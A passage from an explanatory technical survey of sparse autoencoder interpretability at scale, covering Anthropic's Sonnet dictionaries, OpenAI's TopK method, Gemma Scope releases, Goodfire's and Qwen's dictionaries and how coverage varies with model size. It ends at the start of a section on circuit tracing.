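Large training runs cost too much for trial and error, so "Scaling Monosemanticity", the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, used scaling laws to decide how to divide compute between the number of latents and the number of training steps. Laboratories already used scaling laws for training language models. For a given model width, an autoencoder's compute grows with the number of latents times the number of steps. The team trained smaller autoencoders with many combinations of the two and found the best combination for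 each compute budget. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by a similar proportion. The best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of steps. With 100 times the compute, for example, the best autoencoder would have somewhat more than 10 times as many latents and train for somewhat fewer than 10 times as many steps.

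The best learning rate fell steadily as the budget grew, so the team used that trend to predict the rate for the large runs and tested only a narrow range around the prediction. Anthropic had recommended this kind of analysis to other groups in April 2024. It also warned that a low loss is an imperfect sign of useful latents, and might stop indicating this at a large enough scale.

The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The table gives the share of each dictionary's latents that were dead at the end of training, meaning they didn't activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column counts the latents related to a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary.

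| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Anthropic could keep latents alive in a dictionary of a million, but most of the compute for the largest one went into latents that never activated.

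All three Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. Bloom's dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small explained 92.6 percent with 65 active latents. The Sonnet dictionaries therefore left a sizeable part of the model's activations unexplained. The two teams prepared their activations differently, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much harder Sonnet was to decompose.

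### What the dictionaries contained, and what they missed

Many latents were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One activated on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about it in Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they clamped this latent, holding it at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

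Another latent activated on errors in computer code. It responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. To test whether the latent affected Sonnet's output, Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value on correct code, and Sonnet predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have had without the mistake. This is good evidence that the method carried over to a production model, because the latent affected the model's output as well as matching a pattern in text.

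The dictionaries were far from complete. To check for a concept, the team gave Sonnet a prompt that named it and took the five latents most active at the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary with 34 million latents covered only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs.

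Whether a concept got its own latent depended mostly on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, that was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. The boroughs without their own latents could still be represented in the reconstruction, since several broader latents can describe a place together, such as one for large cities and one for New York State.

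The researchers also expected the training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, because a rare concept must appear in the data several times for an autoencoder to learn it. Since compute depends on latents times data, it would grow with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer with this method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

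### Finding examples for millions of latents

Like Neuronpedia's, Anthropic's dashboards showed the strongest examples for each latent and some randomly chosen weaker ones. The team had already used Garçon to collect the strongest examples for neurons. The same idea worked for latents, but 34 million latents on a sample of 100 million tokens produce more than 3 quadrillion values, which a single job could no longer process.

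Anthropic split both the tokens and the latents into slices and gave each job one slice of each. For every latent in its slice, a job kept the K tokens with the highest values and 10 × K random tokens on which the latent was active. Further jobs then merged these lists for each latent. The merged list still contains the K strongest tokens in the whole sample, because each of them must also be among the K strongest in its own slice. If K is 20 and there are 100 slices of text, the merge compares only 2,000 candidates to find a latent's strongest tokens.

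The dashboards also show how a latent responds to the words around each example, so the pipeline had to go back for the activations of the neighbouring tokens. At first, Anthropic gave each job a group of latents and let it fetch the data it needed. This was slow because the examples were scattered at random across the whole dataset. The team therefore added a pass in which each job went through one slice of the text and copied the activations that each group of latents would need into a separate file for that group, which kept the data for each group close together. As with the shuffle, reading everything once in order and sorting it into files is faster than jumping around in storage.

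Anthropic concluded that "engineering will be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in AI interpretability". This was in a post meant to recruit engineers, which gave Anthropic a reason to stress the point. But the two examples support it, because neither the shuffle nor the dashboards required new theory about what latents are.

### TopK: choosing the number of active latents

OpenAI's researchers changed the recipe itself more. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, started from the ReLU design of Bricken and colleagues and replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

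$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the scores are 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, and $k$ is 2. TopK passes 5 and 3 to the decoder unchanged, whereas an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would have pushed them towards 4.5 and 2.5. TopK also saves a lot of tuning, because researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of trying different penalties until they get the number they want.

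Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK really removes this shrinkage. They took trained autoencoders, kept the same latents active, and searched for the latent values that best reconstructed each activation. These values were larger on average than the encoder's in the L1 autoencoders, but not in the TopK autoencoders. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also choose better latents.

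The team did much of this testing on GPT-2 small, an open model on which experiments need little compute, although the method was intended for a production model. At the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed the activations better than the L1 design, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. The team repeated some comparisons on GPT-4 and got consistent results, but had less confidence in those runs.

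TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK, which SAELens now recommends, removes this restriction. A TopK autoencoder also adapts to the $k$ it was trained with, so reconstruction gets worse if a researcher later allows many more active latents. Gao and colleagues fixed this by training with two values at once, $k$ and $4k$, which slightly reduced quality at $k$ itself.

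### Keeping 16 million latents alive

Up to 90 percent of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues had revived dead latents by resampling them. By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped resampling and instead gradually increased the L1 penalty at the start of training, but 65 percent of the latents in its largest dictionary were still dead.

As one of two other measures, OpenAI's team started training with each latent's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder weights, so each latent initially detected the same direction it wrote. The encoder and decoder weights could then diverge during training. Anthropic had independently chosen the same initialization.

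They also added a second loss, AuxK, which resembles the ghost gradients that Bloom had tried. The autoencoder first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The 512 dead latents with the highest scores then try to reconstruct that error, and their attempt is $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$$

If the dictionary has no latent for legal language, for example, the reconstruction error on contracts will be large, and the dead latents that best fit that error will shift towards it. One of them may eventually activate strongly enough to be in the top $k$. AuxK adds about 10 percent to the compute needed for training.

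Only 7 percent of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest dictionary were dead by the same 10-million-token test that Anthropic used. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size. Anthropic's team later reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that TopK brought a significant improvement over the L1 design in its own work too.

### One dictionary in 512 pieces

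Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Bloom had used 300 million tokens and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. Multiplying the ratio of tokens by the ratio of latents gives about 90,000 times as much arithmetic for the GPT-4 dictionary, before counting GPT-4's greater width.

OpenAI hasn't published that width. If it were 10,000, the dictionary would have more than 300 billion parameters and would need over 5 TB of memory during training, at the 16 bytes per parameter assumed earlier for SAELens. No typical machine could hold that alone, so the team used tensor parallelism to split the dictionary into 512 pieces. Each piece had roughly 32,000 latents, not many more than Bloom used in a whole dictionary.

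When an L1 autoencoder is split across GPUs, each GPU can apply ReLU and compute by itself which of its latents are active. TopK selection, however, depends on the scores of all the latents, so the GPUs had to exchange their best candidates at every step to find the overall top $k$. To limit the traffic, the team let each GPU send only about twice its expected share.

Some standard ways of splitting a language model across GPUs, such as pipeline parallelism, did not help with autoencoders, because pipeline parallelism needs many layers and an autoencoder has only two. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, where earlier projects had used a few thousand, so that each GPU would have enough work between exchanges of data with the others.

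They also wrote their own kernels, the low-level routines that run on a GPU, to skip multiplications by zero. If 128 of 16 million latents are active, the decoder needs only about one in every 130,000 of its directions, but ordinary matrix multiplication processes them all. Training an autoencoder involves roughly six large multiplications per batch, and skipping zeros can speed up five of them. The exception is the encoder's forward pass, which has to compute a score for every latent to find the top $k$. In theory, the kernels make training up to six times faster. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than the team's optimized one.

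Some problems appeared only at scale. Training on GPT-4 became unstable at higher learning rates unless the team limited the size of each update, which they hadn't needed to do on GPT-2 small. AuxK very occasionally produced an invalid number, which could have ruined a long run, so the code set the term to zero when it did.

### The loss that remained

To see how much the dictionary missed, Gao and colleagues spliced its reconstructions into GPT-4, as Bloom had done with GPT-2 small. The dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, on a common scale where 0 is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100 is the loss with them unchanged. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale, because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions. If zeroing raised a model's loss from 2 to 12, a score of 98.2 percent would still mean an increase of 0.18.

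The team preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model to perform as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructions. They found it would take 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4. The part of the activations that the dictionary missed may have been small, but losing it cancelled the benefit of the other 90 percent of the compute.

A larger dictionary would help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 runs that predicts the unexplained share of the variance from the number of latents and $k$. With 32 active latents, it predicts 42 percent for a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 30 percent for one of 16 million, and never less than 20 percent for any number of latents. The team suggested that some of the remainder might be unstructured noise. The formula describes fully trained dictionaries, and the team lacked the resources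 to train the largest one that far.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also compared models of increasing size from the GPT-4 family. The method still worked on larger models, but with $k$ fixed, they needed more latents for the same reconstruction quality, and adding latents improved it less.

Some of the GPT-4 latents responded to sophisticated concepts, such as algebraic rings, or to the same idea in several languages. Many others activated with no clear pattern. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

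### The recipe returns to small models

Someone who had trained a dictionary for GPT-2 small would have recognised nearly all the mathematics in both projects. Anthropic used the same architecture with a slightly different penalty, and OpenAI first tested its new activation rule and its fix for dead latents on GPT-2. That person's code would have been much less useful, because it could not shuffle 100 TB of data, split one dictionary across hundreds of GPUs or search 100 million tokens for examples of every latent. The scaling laws fall somewhere between the mathematics and the code, since they came from language-model training and only make sense for people who can do many trial runs.

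OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* repository contains training code, a viewer, and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The public can browse the GPT-4 latents in the viewer but can't run the GPT-4 autoencoder on new text. The autoencoder's weights would be little use to outsiders anyway, since they have no access to GPT-4's activations. OpenAI's example code uses the open-source library TransformerLens, though only to load GPT-2, and switches off the centring of the model's weights, as SAELens' developers also advise.

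The TopK design from Gao and colleagues spread quickly. *Llama Scope* (2024), which appeared four months later, used it to train dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Two years later, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, still used TopK, in order to avoid shrinkage.

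## Gemma Scope: dictionaries released for whole model families

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the dictionaries for their production models private, but Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for open models and published them all. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total.

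Gemma Scope provides dictionaries for three places in a layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the layer. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models have dictionaries at all three places in every layer. The 27-billion-parameter model has them only for the residual stream, at layers 10, 22 and 34 out of 46. Most dictionaries come in several versions with different numbers of active latents. In total, the release has more than 2,000 sets of weights.

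### Why one large run can replace many small ones

A university group could train a single dictionary of this kind. One with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUs, Google's AI chips. Training used 8 billion tokens, or about 2 million batches, so it took about a day. Producing the activations also takes time. Running Gemma 2 9B up to layer 20 on 8 billion tokens would take around 50 hours on an H100, at the speed assumed earlier.

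Few groups could train dictionaries for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at three places per layer and several levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20 percent of the training compute of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on Gemma Scope. That is about 6 × 10²² operations, or five years on one H100. Once the dictionaries are released, other groups can download them instead of training their own. *Llama Scope*, which covers Llama 3.1 8B, also aimed to reduce redundant training.

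Sharing a dictionary also makes results easier to compare. Two groups that train their own dictionaries will number their latents differently, and each may find latents that the other doesn't. With a shared dictionary, they can refer to a latent by its number and check each other's interpretation. But its flaws also affect everyone who uses it until someone releases a new one.

### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

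Gemma Scope's autoencoders use JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and other members of the team had developed. The encoder computes a score $z_i$ for each latent, as in the ReLU design, and compares it with a threshold $\theta_i$ that the latent learns during training:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose four latents have scores of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, and thresholds of 1, 4, 0.3 and 0.5. JumpReLU outputs 5, 0, 0.4 and 0. The second latent stays off because its score is below its threshold, while the third turns on because its score, though lower, is above its own threshold. TopK with $k = 2$ would keep 5 and 3. JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, while TopK fixes it at $k$.

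The loss penalizes the number of active latents, written $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, and not their size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

This avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. If a latent would ideally have the value $a$ and nothing else is active, leaving it off adds $a^2$ to the loss as reconstruction error, and turning it on adds $\lambda$, whatever its value. With $\lambda = 4$, a latent with $a = 1$ should stay off, because 1 is less than 4. A latent with $a = 3$ should turn on, because 9 is more than 4, and it keeps its full value of 3. An L1 penalty of the same strength would have reduced it to 1.

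The thresholds are hard to train because when one moves slightly, it usually crosses no scores, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Lieberum and colleagues use an approximate gradient that treats the jump at the threshold as spread over a narrow window around it. Only scores inside that window affect the threshold. A window that is too wide makes the approximation poor, while one that is too narrow contains so few scores that the threshold fails to train and too many latents stay active. The team chose a width of 0.001.

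A fixed width makes sense only if activations have a similar size everywhere, but in Gemma 2 their size varies by several orders of magnitude across layers and sites. The team therefore divided each dictionary's training activations by a constant so that their average size was standard. The same settings then worked throughout the model, and the team didn't have to tune hundreds of dictionaries separately. After training, they built the constant into the dictionary's weights, so users can feed it activations straight from the model.

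### Storing and sharing 20 pebibytes

SAELens can compute activations as needed and then discard them. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs on disk, using about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes). The activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, at four bytes per number. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once, so storage saves money as soon as a second dictionary is trained on the same activations.

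Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, whereas Anthropic had built a distributed system to shuffle its whole dataset. They suspected that a perfect shuffle wouldn't improve the results much, but didn't test this. Their buckets were only about twice the size of the buffer that Bloom had used for GPT-2 small, so this step seems to have carried over from the small model nearly unchanged.

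Reading the data back was harder. An autoencoder has only two layers, so it finishes each batch quickly, but a batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B is 59 MB. At 45 milliseconds per batch, one training run must read 1.3 GB per second from disk. Six runs with different sparsity penalties would need nearly 8 GB per second if each read the data separately.

The team put servers between the disks and the training runs. Each server read one continuous slice of the data for one place in the model and kept recent batches in memory for the runs to request, so one read from disk could serve all six runs. Runs that crashed or had wider dictionaries were slower and could miss batches that the server had already dropped. The servers would then go through the data again to supply those batches. The runs therefore didn't all train on the same data in the same order, which the team accepted in return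 for the speed.

For all but the narrowest dictionaries, the team used tensor parallelism, which gives each chip a share of the latents. The chips then only have to add up their partial reconstructions, which come to 15 million numbers. With data parallelism, every chip would hold the whole dictionary, and the chips would have to combine their gradients for all 940 million parameters after each batch. JumpReLU suits tensor parallelism because each latent has its own threshold, so the chips don't have to compare scores as they do with TopK.

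Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries with an internal codebase, but Google DeepMind (2024) published Mishax, the tool that adapted this codebase to new Gemma models. Most researchers who use Gemma Scope need only the weights and a library such as SAELens to load them.

### Checking the first release

The team tested the dictionaries by replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much the loss rose. Dictionaries for the residual stream raised the loss more than those for attention or MLP outputs, even though all three missed a similar share of the variance. Later layers receive all their information through the residual stream, so even a small error there affects all of them. A single MLP adds only a little to the stream, so the model can tolerate a larger error in its output.

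The reconstructions were worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because the training text was mostly English. Using two bytes per number instead of four made almost no difference, so users need only half the memory. Human raters found JumpReLU latents about as interpretable as those from TopK and from another recent design, but JumpReLU gave slightly better reconstructions for the same number of active latents.

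One result from GPT-2 small didn't carry over to Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found that transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes, raised the smaller model's loss less than autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 2 2B. They suggested that transcoders might not scale as well to larger or more modern models, that JumpReLU might help autoencoders more than transcoders, that the two projects' training methods differed, or that one project had a bug. The two studies differed in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

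### Gemma Scope 2

The second release, in December 2025, covers Google's Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for every layer of all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again at three places per layer. They added transcoders for every layer and some dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports a total of more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much data as for the first release.

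For the 27-billion-parameter models, coverage grew from 3 of 46 layers to all 62. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's own post, lists four autoencoders for each place in each layer, one for each combination of two sizes (about 16,000 or 262,000 latents) and two levels of sparsity. Four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth, still have a wider selection than the rest, with up to a million latents for the residual stream.

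McDougall and colleagues kept the learning rate, batch size and JumpReLU window width from the first release, and used them for models that differ in size by a factor of 100. This is good evidence that a training recipe can carry over within a model family. They changed the loss, however, by adding two penalties. The new sparsity penalty pushes the number of active latents up or down towards a chosen target, so researchers no longer have to guess which $\lambda$ will produce that number. Another penalty discourages latents that activate very often. Its aggressive form eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

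The team also adopted Matryoshka training, which addresses a problem called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for landmarks and another for the Colosseum. Both should be active at the word "Colosseum". But the sparsity penalty penalizes each active latent, so training can lower the loss by adding the landmark direction to the Colosseum latent and leaving the landmark latent off. A researcher who then uses the landmark latent to find landmarks will miss the Colosseum, with no sign that anything is wrong.

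In Matryoshka training, the dictionary has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with only a small group of latents from the start of the list, then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. If the sizes of the first $m$ latents are taken from a set $M$, the reconstruction part of the loss becomes

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only those first $m$ latents. If the landmark latent is in the smallest group and the Colosseum latent isn't, the small group needs the landmark latent at "Colosseum", so it has to stay on. The remedy has a cost of its own. A group with too few latents may merge concepts that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. Chanin's *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes absorption and hedging as pulling the encoder in opposite directions, at least in toy models.

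Dictionaries for every layer may be too large for most people to use together. One dictionary with 262,000 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 2.8 billion parameters. One for each of the 62 layers would take 350 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than six times as much as the model. The team recommends choosing from the four well-covered layers for steering, and using narrower transcoders to trace computations in the bigger models. It had already given fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, and released all of this as a service to other researchers.

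### What the second evaluation measured

McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens to measure the rise in the model's loss and the share of variance that each dictionary missed. To measure interpretability, they replaced human raters with a language model. It read passages on which a latent was active and passages on which it wasn't, wrote an explanation, and then used the explanation to pick out the active passages from a shuffled list. More active latents and wider dictionaries improved the reconstruction without making the latents much harder to interpret, although frequently active latents scored slightly worse.

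Most of the published evidence on the quality of the Gemma 3 dictionaries comes from the 1B model. Gemma Scope 2 says it gives reconstruction results for the middle of each Gemma 3 model, but the chart covers only 1B. The interpretability scores also come from 1B, as does a check that the earlier latents in Matryoshka dictionaries activate more often. Only the chart of how often latents activate covers several model sizes. The first Gemma Scope paper included reconstruction curves for all three layers it covered in the 27B model, so the later release offers far more dictionaries at that size but less published evidence of their quality. The Gemma 3 27B dictionaries may be as good as the small ones, since they were trained the same way, but anyone planning to use one should measure its reconstruction first.

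### Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1

The best-known public dictionaries for models above 27 billion parameters come from Goodfire. Its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50 of 80. Goodfire trained it on the model's activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. On average, 121 latents are active per token, compared with 91 in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, which also covers a single layer.

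Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the method as broadly the same as for smaller models. The researchers tested the latents by steering, in one case strengthening a pirate latent while asking the model about the Andromeda Galaxy. The model began to talk like a pirate at a strength of about 0.4. Nearly all its facts were still right at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1, and every factual claim was wrong at 1.4. The language model that graded the answers still gave high scores at 1.4 because it judged only coherence and style, so a high score doesn't show that steering left the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

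The public dictionary is also incomplete. Before releasing it, Goodfire removed about 3.5 percent of the latents, which were either dead or related to harmful content. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it removed about 30 percent. Safety researchers may want the missing latents, but they have to request them by email. Goodfire also offered the model and its latents through an online demo and a programming interface, but it had deprecated both by February 2026. People who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

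In 2025 Goodfire moved to a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from China with 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two dictionaries for layer 37, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The team needed its own inference engine to run R1 and collect the activations. Since few outsiders can run the model, the company also published databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly, so people can at least look up what the latents respond to.

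The dictionaries are small. R1's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, and the mathematics dictionary has only four latents for each, or 28,672 in total, according to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. The dictionary has about 410 million parameters, less than half as many as a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, although R1 is about 75 times larger than that model. If larger models represent more concepts, as the results from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 suggest, this dictionary probably misses most of R1's concepts.

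Steering also worked differently on R1 than on other models. Goodfire's researchers normally start steering at the first token of the response, but on R1 they had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95 percent of R1's English reasoning starts with "Okay,", so the researchers suspect that the model treats the opening as part of the prompt. When they made some latents too strong, R1 returned to its normal behaviour before eventually becoming incoherent. They hadn't seen either effect in models without reasoning training, but they hadn't studied the effects systematically. A researcher used to steering small chat models could easily have concluded that the R1 dictionary was broken.

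### Releases in 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team released the broadest set of dictionaries from a Chinese laboratory with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers only the residual stream, but does so at every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. The team used TopK with 50 or 100 active latents and OpenAI's remedy for dead latents at its original strength of 1/32. Almost no latents were dead at the end of training. The team left out unusually large activations, which often occurred at the first token of a text and made training less stable.

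Two of the seven models are mixtures of experts, for which parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a dictionary. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, most of them in its experts, but its residual stream is only 2,048 numbers wide, the same as in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The narrower dictionaries for the two models are therefore the same size, about 134 million parameters per layer. The Qwen team used some of the compute this saved to train wider dictionaries for the mixtures of experts, with 64 latents for each number in the stream. R1 also has more parameters than Llama 3.3 70B but a narrower stream. For these models, the main difficulty is running the model to collect the activations.

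Other groups have released less complete sets. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* covers three places per layer for Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only some layers of the residual stream for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Individuals have also begun to cover larger models. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, while those for the newer Gemma 4 31B come from outside the company. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka dictionary for layer 30. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger published a 43,008-latent dictionary for each of the model's 60 layers. He selected and labelled 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 out of about 2.6 million.

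A suite can also cover every layer of a model with dictionaries that had little training. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of another Qwen model, but each dictionary was trained on only 110 million tokens, all related to coding. Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens of general text, over 70 times as many. The coding dictionaries may suit their purpose, which was to help train a faster text generator, but they are a poor choice for studying how the model handles medical advice.

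### Coverage by model size

The table compares some of the main releases. "Places" counts the kinds of activation that have autoencoders in each layer, such as the residual stream or the MLP's output.

| Model | Parameters | Layers covered | Places | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 26 of 26 | 3 | Google DeepMind |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 of 32 | 3 | Fudan University |
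| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 42 of 42 | 3 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 3 of 46 | 1 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 of 62 | 3 | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 64 of 64 | 1 | Alibaba |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 60 of 60 | 1 | Kruger |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 40 of 40 | 1 | Alibaba |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 of 80 | 1 | Goodfire |
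| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1 of 61 | 1 | Goodfire |

Layer coverage drops suddenly as models get larger. In 2024 the drop came between 9 and 27 billion parameters, and by 2026 it came somewhere between 35 and 70 billion. Other releases for large models fit this pattern. qresearch's *SAEs* include one for layer 48 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Goodfire has since collected activations from one layer of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic and OpenAI each studied a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, respectively.

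With a dictionary for only one layer, researchers can still steer a model or look for signs of a concept in that layer's activations. But they can't follow a computation from layer to layer, and they may miss concepts that the model represents mainly in other layers.

The drop is probably due more to budgets than to any technical limit. Storing residual-stream activations for 8 billion tokens from all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, at four bytes per number, would take about 21 petabytes. Google DeepMind stored five times as much for Gemma Scope 2. But the companies that can afford this have mostly spent the money on their own model families, and none of the Gemma 3 models or the Qwen models in Qwen-Scope has more than 35 billion parameters.

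### Why a dictionary belongs to one model

A dictionary is a list of directions in one model's activations, and another model uses different directions for the same concepts. The activations often differ in size too. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions and Gemma 3 27B's has 5,376, so a dictionary for one can't be used on the other.

A dictionary trained on one model won't necessarily work on another whose activations are the same size. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 numbers per token, but each started from random weights and learned to arrange information differently. For example, if two models had just two numbers per token, the first might represent landmarks in the direction (1, 0) and the second in the direction (0, 1). When the second model reads "Colosseum", its activation might be (0, 3). The first model's landmark latent would take the dot product of this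 with (1, 0), get 0 and stay off. The code would run without an error, but the results would be meaningless.

For the same reason, a dictionary usually works only at the layer it came from. The training recipe can be reused on a new model, as it was from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but someone has to pay to train new dictionaries. Researchers who want to build on a well-studied dictionary therefore have a reason to stay with an older model.

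### From a base model to its chat version

Chat models are an important exception. Developers make them by taking a base model trained to predict text and fine-tuning it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights relatively little, so most directions should keep their meaning.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on the chat version. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat model and spliced in reconstructions from two sets of dictionaries, one trained on each version. Both sets raised the loss only a little, the base model's slightly more. The base model's dictionaries also missed a larger share of the variance, and the gap between the two sets was wider on that measure.

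The team's explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds a few new ones for chat that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base dictionary would miss the new features, which would increase the unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss. If this is right, a small rise in loss is only weak evidence that a base dictionary is good enough for safety research. The dictionary could be missing a feature that matters only for whether the model refuses a request, and the average loss would barely rise.

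The test also somewhat favored the base dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues had trained the chat dictionaries on the same documents as the base dictionaries, not on real conversations. They added only the marker that opens a user's message before each document and the marker that opens the model's reply after it. Dictionaries trained on real responses might have done better and widened the gap. The team suggested fine-tuning base dictionaries on chats and testing them on conversations with several turns.

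In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues followed the first suggestion. They took user prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and continued training each base dictionary on the resulting activations. This was faster than starting from random weights. It also makes a latent in the base model easier to compare with its counterpart in the chat model, which could help researchers see what fine-tuning changed.

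## Circuit tracing: from Claude 3.5 Haiku to small open models

Circuit tracing follows a computation from layer to layer, which a dictionary for a single layer can't do. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which latents contributed to one answer and how strongly each affected the others. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 with results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model at the time. An open version for models of 1 and 2 billion parameters followed two months later.

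Part of the method had started on small open models, though. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study how GPT-2 small handles "greater than" comparisons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially the same as in that earlier work. They added a new kind of transcoder, a way to account for its errors, better pruning and an interactive viewer.

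### Building an attribution graph

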